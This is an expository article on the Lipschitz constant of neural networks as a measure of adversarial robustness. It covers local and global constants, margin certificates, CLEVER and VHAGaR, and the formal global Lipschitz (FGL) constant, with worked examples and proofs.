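# The Global Lipschitz Constant of a Neural Network as a Dataset-Independent Measure of Robustness, and the Formal Global Lipschitz (FGL) Constant

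## What does a Lipschitz constant say about a neural network?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If a neural network has a constant of 5, moving the input by some distance, from any starting point and in any direction, moves the output by at most five times that distance. The constant is used to measure robustness, which is how well a network's predictions withstand small changes to the input. It depends only on the network's parameters, so computing it requires no test data.

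The exact global Lipschitz constant is infeasible to compute for most networks of practical size. Most research on global constants instead studies a somewhat larger quantity, which *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) named the formal global Lipschitz (FGL) constant.

### Networks and adversarial perturbations

A feed-forward network turns a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into one or more output numbers. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), passes each result through a simple non-linear function σ, and repeats the process with the next matrix. Wang and colleagues write the steps as

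f₁(x) = W¹x + b₁, and then fᵢ(x) = Wⁱσ(fᵢ₋₁(x)) + bᵢ for i = 2, 3 and so on,

where Wⁱ holds the weights of layer i and bᵢ its biases. The result of the last step is the output f(x). A network with two weight matrices is a two-layer network, and it has one hidden layer between input and output. The most common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit is therefore either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. A classifier ends in one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

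An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that alters the network's prediction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for altered images that look the same as the originals to a person but that the network gets wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues credit Biggio and co-workers with independently finding the weakness, as a security problem, in both neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier).

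Such perturbations take little computation to find but seldom occur by chance unless they are large, so a network can do well on noisy test images and still fail against someone who looks for the worst case. Testing against known attacks is not enough either, because people keep developing better ones. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that researchers found weaknesses in many of the defences accepted at one 2018 conference soon after the acceptances were announced. A certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction, avoids this problem because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

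### The definition, and two ways to measure a change

Take a network with a single output. It is Lipschitz if some number K satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant L. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and L depends on the rule.

The literature mostly uses two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, brightening one pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in both norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is still a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, but its ℓ2 size is 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a faint change to every pixel at once, while an ℓ2 limit of the same size requires the change to be either even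 fainter or confined to a few pixels.

Not every function has a finite Lipschitz constant. The slope of x² grows without limit as x grows, so no single K works for all inputs. Feed-forward networks made of standard layers have a finite constant, but dot-product attention, the central component of the transformers behind large language models, does not. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that attention's sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so a finite bound exists only within a limited region.

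### From slopes to the constant

A linear function shows where the Lipschitz constant comes from. If f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the input changes by δ = (δ₁, δ₂), the output changes by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, whatever the starting point.

With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the change that moves the output most is δ = (0.6, −0.8), which points along the slope. It moves the output by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so L is 5 for ℓ2 changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, each coordinate can change by up to 1. The worst change is δ = (1, −1), which moves the output by 3 + 4 = 7, so L is 7 for ℓ∞ changes.

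Both answers are norms of the same gradient, (3, −4), which lists the function's slope in each coordinate. The 5 is its Euclidean length, √(9 + 16), and the 7 is its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. In general, by Hölder's inequality, the output of a linear function with gradient g moves by at most ‖g‖_q × ‖δ‖ₚ, where δ is the change in the input and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual norm. For ℓ2 changes the dual norm is ℓ2, and for ℓ∞ changes it is ℓ1.

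The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. A linear score over 784 pixels in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 has a gradient with Euclidean length 2.8 but ℓ1 norm 78.4, so changing every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 0.784. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this sort of linear behaviour, rather than non-linearity or overfitting, was the main cause of networks' vulnerability. Multiplying an ℓ2 constant by the square root of the number of inputs, here 28, always gives a valid ℓ∞ bound. But if a function depends on only one pixel, its two constants are equal and the converted bound is 28 times too large. Wang and colleagues regard such conversions as too loose to be useful.

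A network with ReLU units is not linear, and its gradient changes from place to place. For a two-layer network with hidden weights W and output weights u, the gradient is

∇f(x) = Wᵀ diag(y) uᵀ,

where y has a 1 for each hidden unit that is on at x and a 0 for each unit that is off. In words: take the row of W belonging to each active unit, multiply it by that unit's output weight, and add up the results. Deeper networks follow the same pattern, with one such list of ones and zeros between each pair of weight matrices. The biases do not appear in the formula, though they help determine which units are on.

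The constant is then the supremum, over all inputs, of the gradient's dual norm (the supremum is the smallest number that none of the values exceeds):

L = sup ‖∇f(x)‖_q, taken over all x.

Along the straight line from x to x′, each small step changes the output by at most the dual norm of the local gradient times the step's length, so the total change is at most the supremum of that dual norm times ‖x − x′‖. Hence L cannot be larger than the supremum. It also cannot be smaller, because near a point with a steep gradient, a tiny step in the worst direction gives a ratio of output change to step length as close to that gradient's dual norm as one likes. Luo and colleagues point out that the upper bound needs a convex domain, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The space of all input vectors is convex. The argument also holds for ReLU networks, even though a ReLU's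 slope is undefined at zero, because by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere.

The function f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − 4·ReLU(x₂) is a nonlinear example small enough to check by hand. Its gradient is (3, −4) where both inputs are positive, (3, 0) where only x₁ is positive, (0, −4) where only x₂ is positive, and (0, 0) where both are negative. The largest Euclidean length among these is 5, so L is 5 for ℓ2 changes, even though the function is constant over a quarter of the plane.

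### The margin certificate

A constant becomes a statement about predictions once it meets the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. Call this difference g(x), suppose that it equals m at the input in question, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. A change δ can lower g by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than m/L. No change below that size can make the rival overtake.

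With m = 2 and L = 5, the certified radius is 0.4. If g is the linear function, it equals 6 − 4 = 2 at the point (2, 1). Moving 0.4 in the worst direction leads to (1.76, 1.32), where g equals 5.28 − 5.28 = 0, a tie. So for a linear score difference, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For ℓ∞ changes, the radius is 2/7, about 0.29.

For non-linear networks the certificate can undershoot. The ReLU version of the example also equals 2 at the point (2/3, −10), which again yields a radius of 0.4. Yet the nearest tie is 2/3 away, because the second unit is off in that part of the plane and the slope there is 3 instead of 5. (A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only a region around the input, can recover some of this loss.)

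When there are more than two classes, each competing class has its own margin and constant, and the radius is the smallest ratio of margin to constant. The class with the second-highest score does not always give the smallest ratio. A class 2 points behind with a constant of 5 gives a radius of 0.4, while a class 3 points behind with a constant of 10 gives only 0.3.

Many papers instead use a single constant for the whole score vector, which introduces an extra factor. If the score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm, the gap between two of its entries can shrink by up to √2 L‖δ‖₂, because one score may fall while the other rises. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore certify a radius of m/(√2 L) for ℓ2 changes. The factor is 2 when both inputs and scores are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Anyone comparing published constants has to check whether they apply to the full score vector or to the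 score difference. At margin 2, a constant of 5 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.28 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

Because the radius is m/L, neither the margin m nor the Lipschitz constant L means much alone. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the predictions unchanged and increases both m and L tenfold, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with an ordinary image classifier, whose margin at a given image may be much larger than that of a network with a controlled constant, yet fall to zero within a far shorter distance of the image.

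A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. If the network is confidently wrong about a certified image, it will give every image within the certified radius the same wrong label. For this reason, researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate reaches a chosen radius. Unlike L, this figure depends on test data. Once L is known, certifying a new input takes a single run of the network to compute the margin.

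### Why certification needs an upper bound

If L is not known exactly, a proven upper bound U still gives a valid guarantee, because the radius m/U is at most m/L. In the example, a proof that L is at most 10 certifies a radius of 0.2, which is half the radius the true constant would give.

Slack of this kind is common. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) gives the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, a Lipschitz constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. A bound based on the older figure is larger than necessary, but every certificate derived from it remains true.

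A lower bound is not safe in this way, because the search that produces it can miss the steepest slope. If a search in the ReLU example samples only points where x₁ is negative, the steepest gradient it finds has length 4, which suggests a radius of 0.5 at margin 2. But at the point (2, 1), where the slope is steeper, a change of length 0.45 in the worst direction lowers the score difference to −0.25 and flips the prediction.

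Tsuzuku and colleagues state that the margin divided by an upper bound on L is at most the margin divided by L, which is at most the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. To see how tight these inequalities were, they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. They noted that such estimates are only lower bounds, so the second inequality is no longer guaranteed when an estimate replaces L. For a network trained without controlling its constant, their provable upper bound was about 40 times the estimate.

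### The first bounds on a network

According to Virmaux and Scaman, the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant appeared in the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced the term "adversarial example". Szegedy and colleagues analyzed the network layer by layer, looking for an explanation of these examples. If one step magnifies changes by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two in sequence magnify them by at most 6. A bias shifts both inputs of a pair equally, so it cancels out of the difference. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so its constant is 1. For ℓ2 changes, the constant of each weight matrix is its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying these norms together gives an upper bound on L for the whole network.

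Szegedy and colleagues did this calculation for AlexNet, then a well-known image classifier, and obtained large values. They cautioned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. The product assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can, which need not happen. A small bound does rule out adversarial examples, up to the size that the margin allows.

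## How does robustness over all inputs differ from robustness around data points?

The product of spectral norms bounds a network's behaviour at every possible input. Most research on robustness concerns a narrower property, whether the prediction is stable near one particular input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier F as ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

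Certified robust accuracy is computed by checking this condition at each point of a test set. A figure of 60% at ε = 0.5 is also a fair estimate for new inputs from the same source as the test set, but not for other inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that a network can be robust around known inputs without being robust around unseen ones, and that the input space has too many dimensions to cover with any practical number of neighbourhoods.

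*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines the local Lipschitz constant as the smallest K that satisfies the Lipschitz inequality for all pairs of inputs inside a chosen region. The region is usually a small ball around a data point. Enlarging it never lowers the local constant, which equals the global constant L once the region covers the whole input space.

### An example with a steep ramp away from the data

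A function of one variable shows how far apart the two constants can be:

f(x) = x + 99·ReLU(x − 5) − 99·ReLU(x − 5.01).

Below 5, both ReLUs are off and the slope is 1. Between 5 and 5.01, only one is on and the slope is 100. Above 5.01, their contributions cancel and the slope returns to 1. The output therefore climbs from 5 to 6 over a ramp 0.01 wide. The global constant is 100, but if all the data lie in [0, 1], the local constant around any data point is 1 as long as the ball does not reach the ramp.

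Suppose a classifier chooses class A when f(x) is above 0.5 and class B otherwise. At x = 0.9 the margin is 0.4. The local constant certifies a radius of 0.4, which is the distance to the boundary, while the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.004. For a user whose inputs all stay in [0, 1], the global guarantee is correct but nearly useless.

Suppose the same function also separates two further classes at f(x) = 5.5. At the input x = 5.004, f(x) = 5.4, so the margin is 0.1. The global constant certifies a radius of 0.001, which is again the exact distance to the boundary at x = 5.005. A user who assumed that the constant of 1 measured on the data also held here would claim a radius of 0.1, which is a hundred times too large, and no amount of testing on [0, 1] would reveal the error.

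The local constant measures how sensitive the function is around the data points examined, while the global constant L measures the worst case over all inputs without showing where it occurs. A user who knows only that L is 100 cannot tell whether the steep part lies among the data points or far from them.

### What "independent of the dataset" means

Because L depends only on the network's parameters, the same value applies to every input the network will receive, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. The training data still affect L through the weights, so the same architecture trained on other data would have a different constant. Certifying a particular input also requires that input's margin. In the example, L = 100 certifies a radius of 0.004 at x = 0.9 but only 0.0001 at x = 0.51, where the margin is 0.01. Determining how many real inputs have margins large enough to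 be useful requires data.

### Guarantees from the slopes near one input

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Let c be the predicted class at x, and let Kⱼ(R) be the largest dual norm of ∇f_c − ∇fⱼ anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. They call Kⱼ(R) the local cross-Lipschitz constant, because it concerns the difference between two class scores. No change smaller than

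α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Kⱼ(R) }

can alter the prediction. The fraction is the familiar margin divided by a constant. The cap at R is necessary because the constant holds only inside the ball.

The ramp example shows why the formula searches over R. At x = 0.9, the function has slope 1 throughout a ball of radius 0.2, so the fraction is 0.4, but the guarantee is capped at the radius, 0.2. A ball of radius 10 includes the ramp, which raises the constant to 100 and lowers the guarantee to 0.004. The best choice is R = 0.4, where the cap and the fraction both equal 0.4.

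Bounding Kⱼ(R) for a real network is the hard part. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for one hidden layer with a smooth approximation of ReLU. Moving the input by at most R changes the value entering a hidden unit by at most R times the length of that unit's weight vector. This limits the unit's possible slopes, and combining the limits for every pair of units bounds the gradient. With more layers, nearly every path through the network needs separate treatment, and the amount of computation grows rapidly.

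They also argued against global constants because they thought an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes. Its global constant would reflect only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global bounds of the kind Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. But these are upper bounds, and the true constants may have been closer together or further apart. The global bound was also looser because it added separate bounds for two class scores, and that sum can exceed a bound on their difference.

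Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended the guarantee to ReLU networks and proposed a way to apply it to large ones. Their score, CLEVER (short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), replaces the proven bound on the local constant with a statistical estimate. The procedure for one image and one rival class is:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient of the score difference at each, and keep the largest dual norm.
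2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows only three families of limiting distributions, and this one has a finite upper end.
4. Take the fitted upper end as the local constant, divide the margin by it, and cap the result at 5.

On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.299 in the ℓ2 norm. A strong attack needed an average change of 0.647 to succeed, so the average score was below the average attack size, as a lower bound should be. For some individual images, however, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack. On another classifier, Inception-v3, this happened for up to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was fairly small, but any excess means that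 the score was not a valid guarantee for that image.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients carry no useful information about nearby adversarial examples. Attacks that follow gradients then fail, and CLEVER, which also relies on gradients, overestimates the network's robustness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small masked region. The remaining concern it identifies is networks with a non-differentiable layer, which it analyses separately. For instance, rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels makes the network's output constant except at sudden jumps, and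 automatic differentiation cannot compute its gradient.

Sampling can also fail without masking. If the ramp in the example still rose by 1 but were only a billionth wide, the chance that even one of CLEVER's 512,000 samples landed on it would be about 1 in 20,000.

### Why no useful classifier is locally robust everywhere

A classifier that uses at least two classes on a connected input space cannot be locally robust at every input, so global robustness needs a different definition. Take one input from each of two classes, join them with a path, and mark points along it, from end to end, less than ε apart. The two ends have different labels, so at least one pair of neighbouring points does too. The classifier is not ε-locally robust at either point in that pair.

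The argument requires only a chain of short steps from one input to the other. Such a chain always exists in a connected space, such as the space of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the allowed inputs instead formed separate groups more than ε apart, a classifier could give different groups different labels and still be robust at every allowed input.

Leino and colleagues fix the definition by adding an output, ⊥, which means the classifier abstains. A classifier is ε-globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. The boundary between two classes then becomes a strip at least ε wide where the classifier abstains.

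They build such a classifier from an ordinary one by means of Lipschitz bounds. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, let Kᵢ be an upper bound on that score's global constant, and let j be the predicted class. The score of ⊥ is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of { yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε }.

This assumes the worst case, in which the predicted class's score falls by Kⱼε while another class's score rises by Kᵢε. If yⱼ is still larger than y⊥, no other class can score higher within distance ε, and the classifier predicts j. Otherwise it abstains. A tighter version replaces the sum Kᵢ + Kⱼ with the Lipschitz constant of the score difference yⱼ − yᵢ.

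A classifier built this way with radius ε/2 is ε-globally robust. Suppose two inputs within ε of each other both receive an answer. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the original classifier must give the midpoint the same label as each input. The two inputs therefore have the same label.

A loose Lipschitz constant makes a classifier abstain more often than necessary. Suppose ε = 0.002 for the classifier with its boundary at f(x) = 0.5, so the construction uses a radius of 0.001. With a constant of 100, the classifier abstains wherever f is within 0.1 of the boundary, from x = 0.4 to x = 0.6. A constant of 1 would narrow this range to 0.499 to 0.501. Even a classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition of global robustness, so judging whether a globally robust classifier is useful requires counting how often it answers correctly on real data.

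### Global verification without a Lipschitz constant

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead deal with the boundary by exempting inputs about which the classifier is unsure. They measure confidence by the predicted class's margin over the runner-up. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed perturbation changes the label of any input assigned to that class with confidence δ or more. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest such δ.

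A Lipschitz constant L gives an upper bound of about Lε on the smallest workable δ, because every input with a margin above Lε keeps its label under perturbations of size ε. This bound can be far too high. In the ramp example with the boundary at 0.5 and ε = 0.002, Lε is 0.2, but the smallest workable δ is just above 0.002 because the slope near the boundary is 1. The ramp does not affect the smallest δ, since no label changes there.

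VHAGaR also handles perturbations that a small norm describes poorly, such as shifting an image, brightening it or blacking out a patch. It expresses the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and tightens lower and upper bounds on δ until they meet or time runs out. On small image classifiers with a three-hour limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier. In exchange for this precision, the result holds for only one class and one range of perturbations, whereas L covers every class and every ε at once.

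In the same experiments, VHAGaR's lower bound on δ was on average 9.2 times higher than the bound found by looking for label changes among dataset images alone. The perturbation could therefore flip the labels of some inputs outside the dataset that the classifiers labelled with far greater confidence than any dataset image it flipped. Some of these inputs may be meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because restricting the search to meaningful images would require a formal definition of a meaningful image, and in general no such definition exists.

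### Do inputs far from the data matter?

If the function in the example never receives an input near 5, its steep ramp is harmless and the constant of 100 is misleading. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue more generally that global bounds are typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour. They prefer local constants, but note that computing these exactly is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

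Distribution shift is a weaker argument for measuring robustness over all inputs than it looks. The inputs a network receives in use often differ from its training data, as when a hospital replaces a scanner or a car drives into fog, and certified accuracy on the old test set is then no longer a reliable guide. But a user can compute a fresh local bound around each new input, however unusual. Distribution shift is therefore a problem for a constant measured once on old data and then reused, but not for local certification in general.

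The better argument for a global constant is that it requires less computation. A local bound must be recomputed for every new input, and its memory use grows with the number of inputs processed together. Leino and colleagues note that most exact methods for checking local robustness run out of memory, or time out after minutes or hours, on moderately large image networks. With a global bound, checking an input takes only the single run of the network that produces the margin. For a system that must decide in real time, this may be reason enough to use a global bound, provided that the bound is small enough to certify anything.

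Leino and colleagues proved that looseness is a problem with particular networks, not with global constants in general. If local constants certify a two-class classifier at radius ε on some finite set of points, then there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and whose global constant certifies all of them at the same radius.

In the proof, differently labelled points in the set must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. The new boundary is placed halfway between differently labelled neighbours, and the new score is the distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 everywhere, and every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary. For the example's data in [0, 1], the function x − 0.5 gives every data point the same label as before, and its global constant is 1 instead of 100.

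The result also weakens the claim that a robust classifier needs sharp transitions. When the classes are well apart, the score can change gradually across the gap. But the theorem only shows that such a function exists. Training may not find it, and even if it does, the computed upper bound may be much larger than the true constant. (A later section covers training with global bounds.)

### Local constants and attack success in practice

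Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for proven local bounds. The method of Xu and Sivaranjani works through a network layer by layer, bounding how far the value entering each unit can move while the input stays inside the chosen ball. If the value entering a ReLU stays positive throughout the ball, its slope there is exactly 1, so the calculation no longer has to allow for a slope of 0. For a 30-layer network, the product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the chosen input had a length of 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the proven local bound fell until it was close to that length.

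Xu and Sivaranjani then compared local bounds with how often attacks succeeded. They trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one in the usual way and the other with a penalty on the size of its gradients. Both classified at least 98% of the test images correctly. They attacked both networks on the test set at eight ℓ2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, and computed local bounds for balls of the same radii around 20 sampled points. At every radius, the network trained with the gradient penalty had a smaller average bound and a lower rate of successful attacks.

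That is weak evidence that local constants predict robustness, because it comes from only two networks and the penalty directly shrinks the quantity that the bounds measure. A stronger test would include many networks trained in different ways and account for their margins.

For the network with the penalty, the local bounds also certified radii that were on average 6.14 times larger than those from the product bound of 236.43. The radii are larger both because the local bounds cover a smaller region and because they are computed with a better method than multiplying norms. A tight global bound would have shown how much each improvement contributed. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods when the region of interest is large, because the local and global constants are then close and the global one takes less computation.

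### Measuring regularity relative to the data

In *Beyond Lipschitz*, Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026) object to describing a network with any single constant. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. When the input moves from −100 to 100, that constant alone limits the change in output only to 200, though the actual change is less than 2. They propose instead the modulus of continuity, ω(t), which is the largest change in output between any two inputs at most t apart. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ω(t)/t.

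For the ramp function, ω(t) = t + 0.99 when t is at least 0.01. The ratio ω(t)/t is 100 at t = 0.01, 10.9 at t = 0.1 and 1.99 at t = 1. Unlike L, the whole curve therefore shows that the function is extremely sensitive only to very small changes, and that the ramp adds at most 0.99 to the effect of any change.

Computing ω exactly requires a search over all pairs of inputs. Dölz and colleagues use only pairs from a dataset and call the result the discrete modulus of continuity. Computing it doesn't require access to the weights, so it works for any architecture. They compare the network's curve with the curve of the data's labels. For a classification task, the label curve is zero up to the smallest distance between two examples of different classes, then jumps to a fixed value. They score the agreement between the two curves, with 1 being a perfect match. On MNIST, networks that fitted the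 data well scored about 0.01 before training and about 0.95 after it.

Restricting the pairs to a dataset gives the method the same limits as local measurement. If all the data lay in [0, 1], the method would assign the ramp function a constant of 1. The discrete curve never lies above the true one, so the constant derived from it is only a lower bound on L and cannot certify robustness. It approaches L as the data fill the input space more densely, but placing just one point in each corner of the space of 784-pixel images would take 2⁷⁸⁴ points. Dölz and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic for trained networks, and have not yet used it in training or tested it on transformers.

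A lower bound can still expose errors in a supposed upper bound. On a network with three layers of 50 units, trained to predict Californian house prices, Dölz and colleagues found two data points whose outputs differed by 5.22 times the distance between them. For the same network, ECLipsE, the global method on which Xu and Sivaranjani built their local one, gave an upper bound of 4.10. If both figures refer to the same function and norm, 4.10 cannot be an upper bound on L. Dölz and colleagues report that ECLipsE had fallen back on its faster variant, but that variant should also produce valid upper bounds, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Numerical error may be the cause. Xu and Sivaranjani warn that the solvers behind such bounds sometimes fail to converge, and their local method checks each layer's solution before using it.

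## What is the formal global Lipschitz constant?

A proven upper bound on L has to hold for every input. Most methods achieve this by removing the input from the calculation. They let the slope of each hidden unit take any value its activation function allows, independently of the other units, and look for the largest gradient that could result. The dual norm of that gradient is the formal global Lipschitz (FGL) constant. It depends on the weight matrices but not on the biases, and it is never below L.

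### From the gradient to the formal constant

The derivation starts from the chain rule. A small change δ in the input changes the values entering the first hidden layer by W¹δ. Each unit multiplies the change it receives by its own slope. In matrix form, this is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has the slopes on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The next weight matrix acts on the result, and the process repeats up to the output. For a network with k hidden layers and a single output, the gradient is therefore

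∇f(x) = (W¹)ᵀ D₁(x) (W²)ᵀ D₂(x) ⋯ Dₖ(x) (Wᵏ⁺¹)ᵀ,

where Dᵢ(x) = diag(σ′(fᵢ(x))) holds the slopes of hidden layer i at the input x.

The weights are constants, so the input affects the gradient only through the slopes. L is the supremum of the gradient's dual norm over all inputs, and nobody can check every input. A ReLU network has only finitely many activation patterns, and all inputs that share a pattern have the same gradient. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024) show in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* that, apart from degenerate networks, L is the largest gradient norm among the patterns that occur. But many patterns may never occur, and checking whether one does means searching for an input that puts every unit on the required side of zero.

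The FGL constant does away with that search. Common activation functions have slopes within a known interval [a, b], which is [0, 1] for ReLU. Replace each slope with a free variable in that interval, and take the maximum:

FGL = max ‖(W¹)ᵀ diag(v₁) (W²)ᵀ diag(v₂) ⋯ diag(vₖ) (Wᵏ⁺¹)ᵀ‖_q,

over all vectors v₁, …, vₖ with entries in [a, b]. As before, q is 2 for ℓ2 changes and 1 for ℓ∞ changes, and the two versions go by the names ℓ2-FGL and ℓ∞-FGL. Wang and colleagues chose the word "formal" because the formula treats the slopes as independent, whereas in the network a single input determines all of them and some combinations are impossible. A vector inside the norm signs, for any choice of slopes, is a formal gradient.

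The interval should be as narrow as the activation function permits. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so for a network with three hidden layers of sigmoid units, using [0, 1] instead of [0, 1/4] makes the result 4³ = 64 times larger. Restricting the input to a ball can narrow the intervals further, and the same formula then bounds the local Lipschitz constant, as Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) point out in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*.

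### Why it is never below L

For differentiable activation functions, there is a short proof that the FGL constant is an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Every actual gradient is also a formal gradient, since the activation slopes lie in [a, b], and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Latorre and colleagues derive the bound this way for smooth functions such as softplus, and exclude ReLU because it is not differentiable at zero.

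A proof that covers ReLU can avoid derivatives altogether. Take any two inputs x and x′, and suppose that the value entering some unit is z for the first and z′ for the second. Because ReLU never decreases and never magnifies a change, there is a number s between 0 and 1 such that

ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) = s(z′ − z).

If z is −1 and z′ is 3, for example, the unit's output rises from 0 to 3 while its input rises by 4, so s is 0.75. Here s is the average slope over the whole step, and it doesn't matter that the step crosses the kink. Doing this for every unit, layer by layer, gives

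f(x′) − f(x) = Wᵏ⁺¹ diag(sₖ) ⋯ W² diag(s₁) W¹ (x′ − x).

This equation is exact for a step of any length, and the biases have cancelled. The product of matrices in front of (x′ − x) is a formal gradient written as a row, so its dual norm is at most the FGL constant. By Hölder's inequality, the output changes by at most FGL × ‖x′ − x‖. This holds for every pair of inputs, so L is at most the FGL constant.

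Wang and colleagues mention an argument of this type, but their main proof extends the idea of a gradient to the kinks. It relies on Jordan and Dimakis (2020). *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* uses Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which at a given point is the set of all limits of gradients at points approaching it, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at zero, the nearby slopes are −1 and 1, so the set contains every number from −1 to 1. Where the gradient exists and varies continuously, the set contains only the gradient.

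Jordan and Dimakis prove that L is the supremum of the dual norm over all members of these sets. The kinks never raise this supremum, because the norm of a weighted average cannot exceed the largest norm among the vectors averaged. L can therefore be computed without considering the kinks. *LipBaB* (2021), which describes an exact method for ReLU networks, reaches the same conclusion.

Wang and colleagues complete the proof by stating that every member of the Clarke Jacobian is a formal gradient. This is true for networks with one hidden layer because their formal gradients form a convex set, which contains all averages of its members. With more layers, an average of two formal gradients may not be a formal gradient. The bound still holds, because the norm of the average is at most the larger of the two norms.

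The reverse inclusion can fail. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so at x = 0 it computes a slope of 2. An upper bound remains valid with such spurious gradients included, because extra candidates can only raise a maximum. An exact computation of L has to exclude them. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the problem affects almost no networks: the weights and biases for which it can arise form a set of measure zero, so a random choice of parameters avoids it with probability 1.

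### Slopes of exactly 0 or 1 are enough

The definition lets each ReLU slope take any value between 0 and 1, but the maximum always occurs at some combination of zeros and ones. If every slope except one, s, is fixed, each entry of the formal gradient is a constant plus a multiple of s, because s appears only once in the matrix product. The gradient's norm is therefore a convex function of s, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends.

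Suppose a network has one input, and one unit contributes −3s to the network's slope while the other units contribute 1. The size of the total, |1 − 3s|, is 1 at s = 0, falls to zero at s = 1/3 and rises to 2 at s = 1, so it is largest at an end of the range. Moving each unit's slope in turn to the end that gives the larger norm never lowers the norm, so the process produces a list of zeros and ones whose norm is at least as large as the original. Sbihi and colleagues prove the result this way for a closely related problem. For other activation functions, the same reasoning puts each slope at one of the ends a and b.

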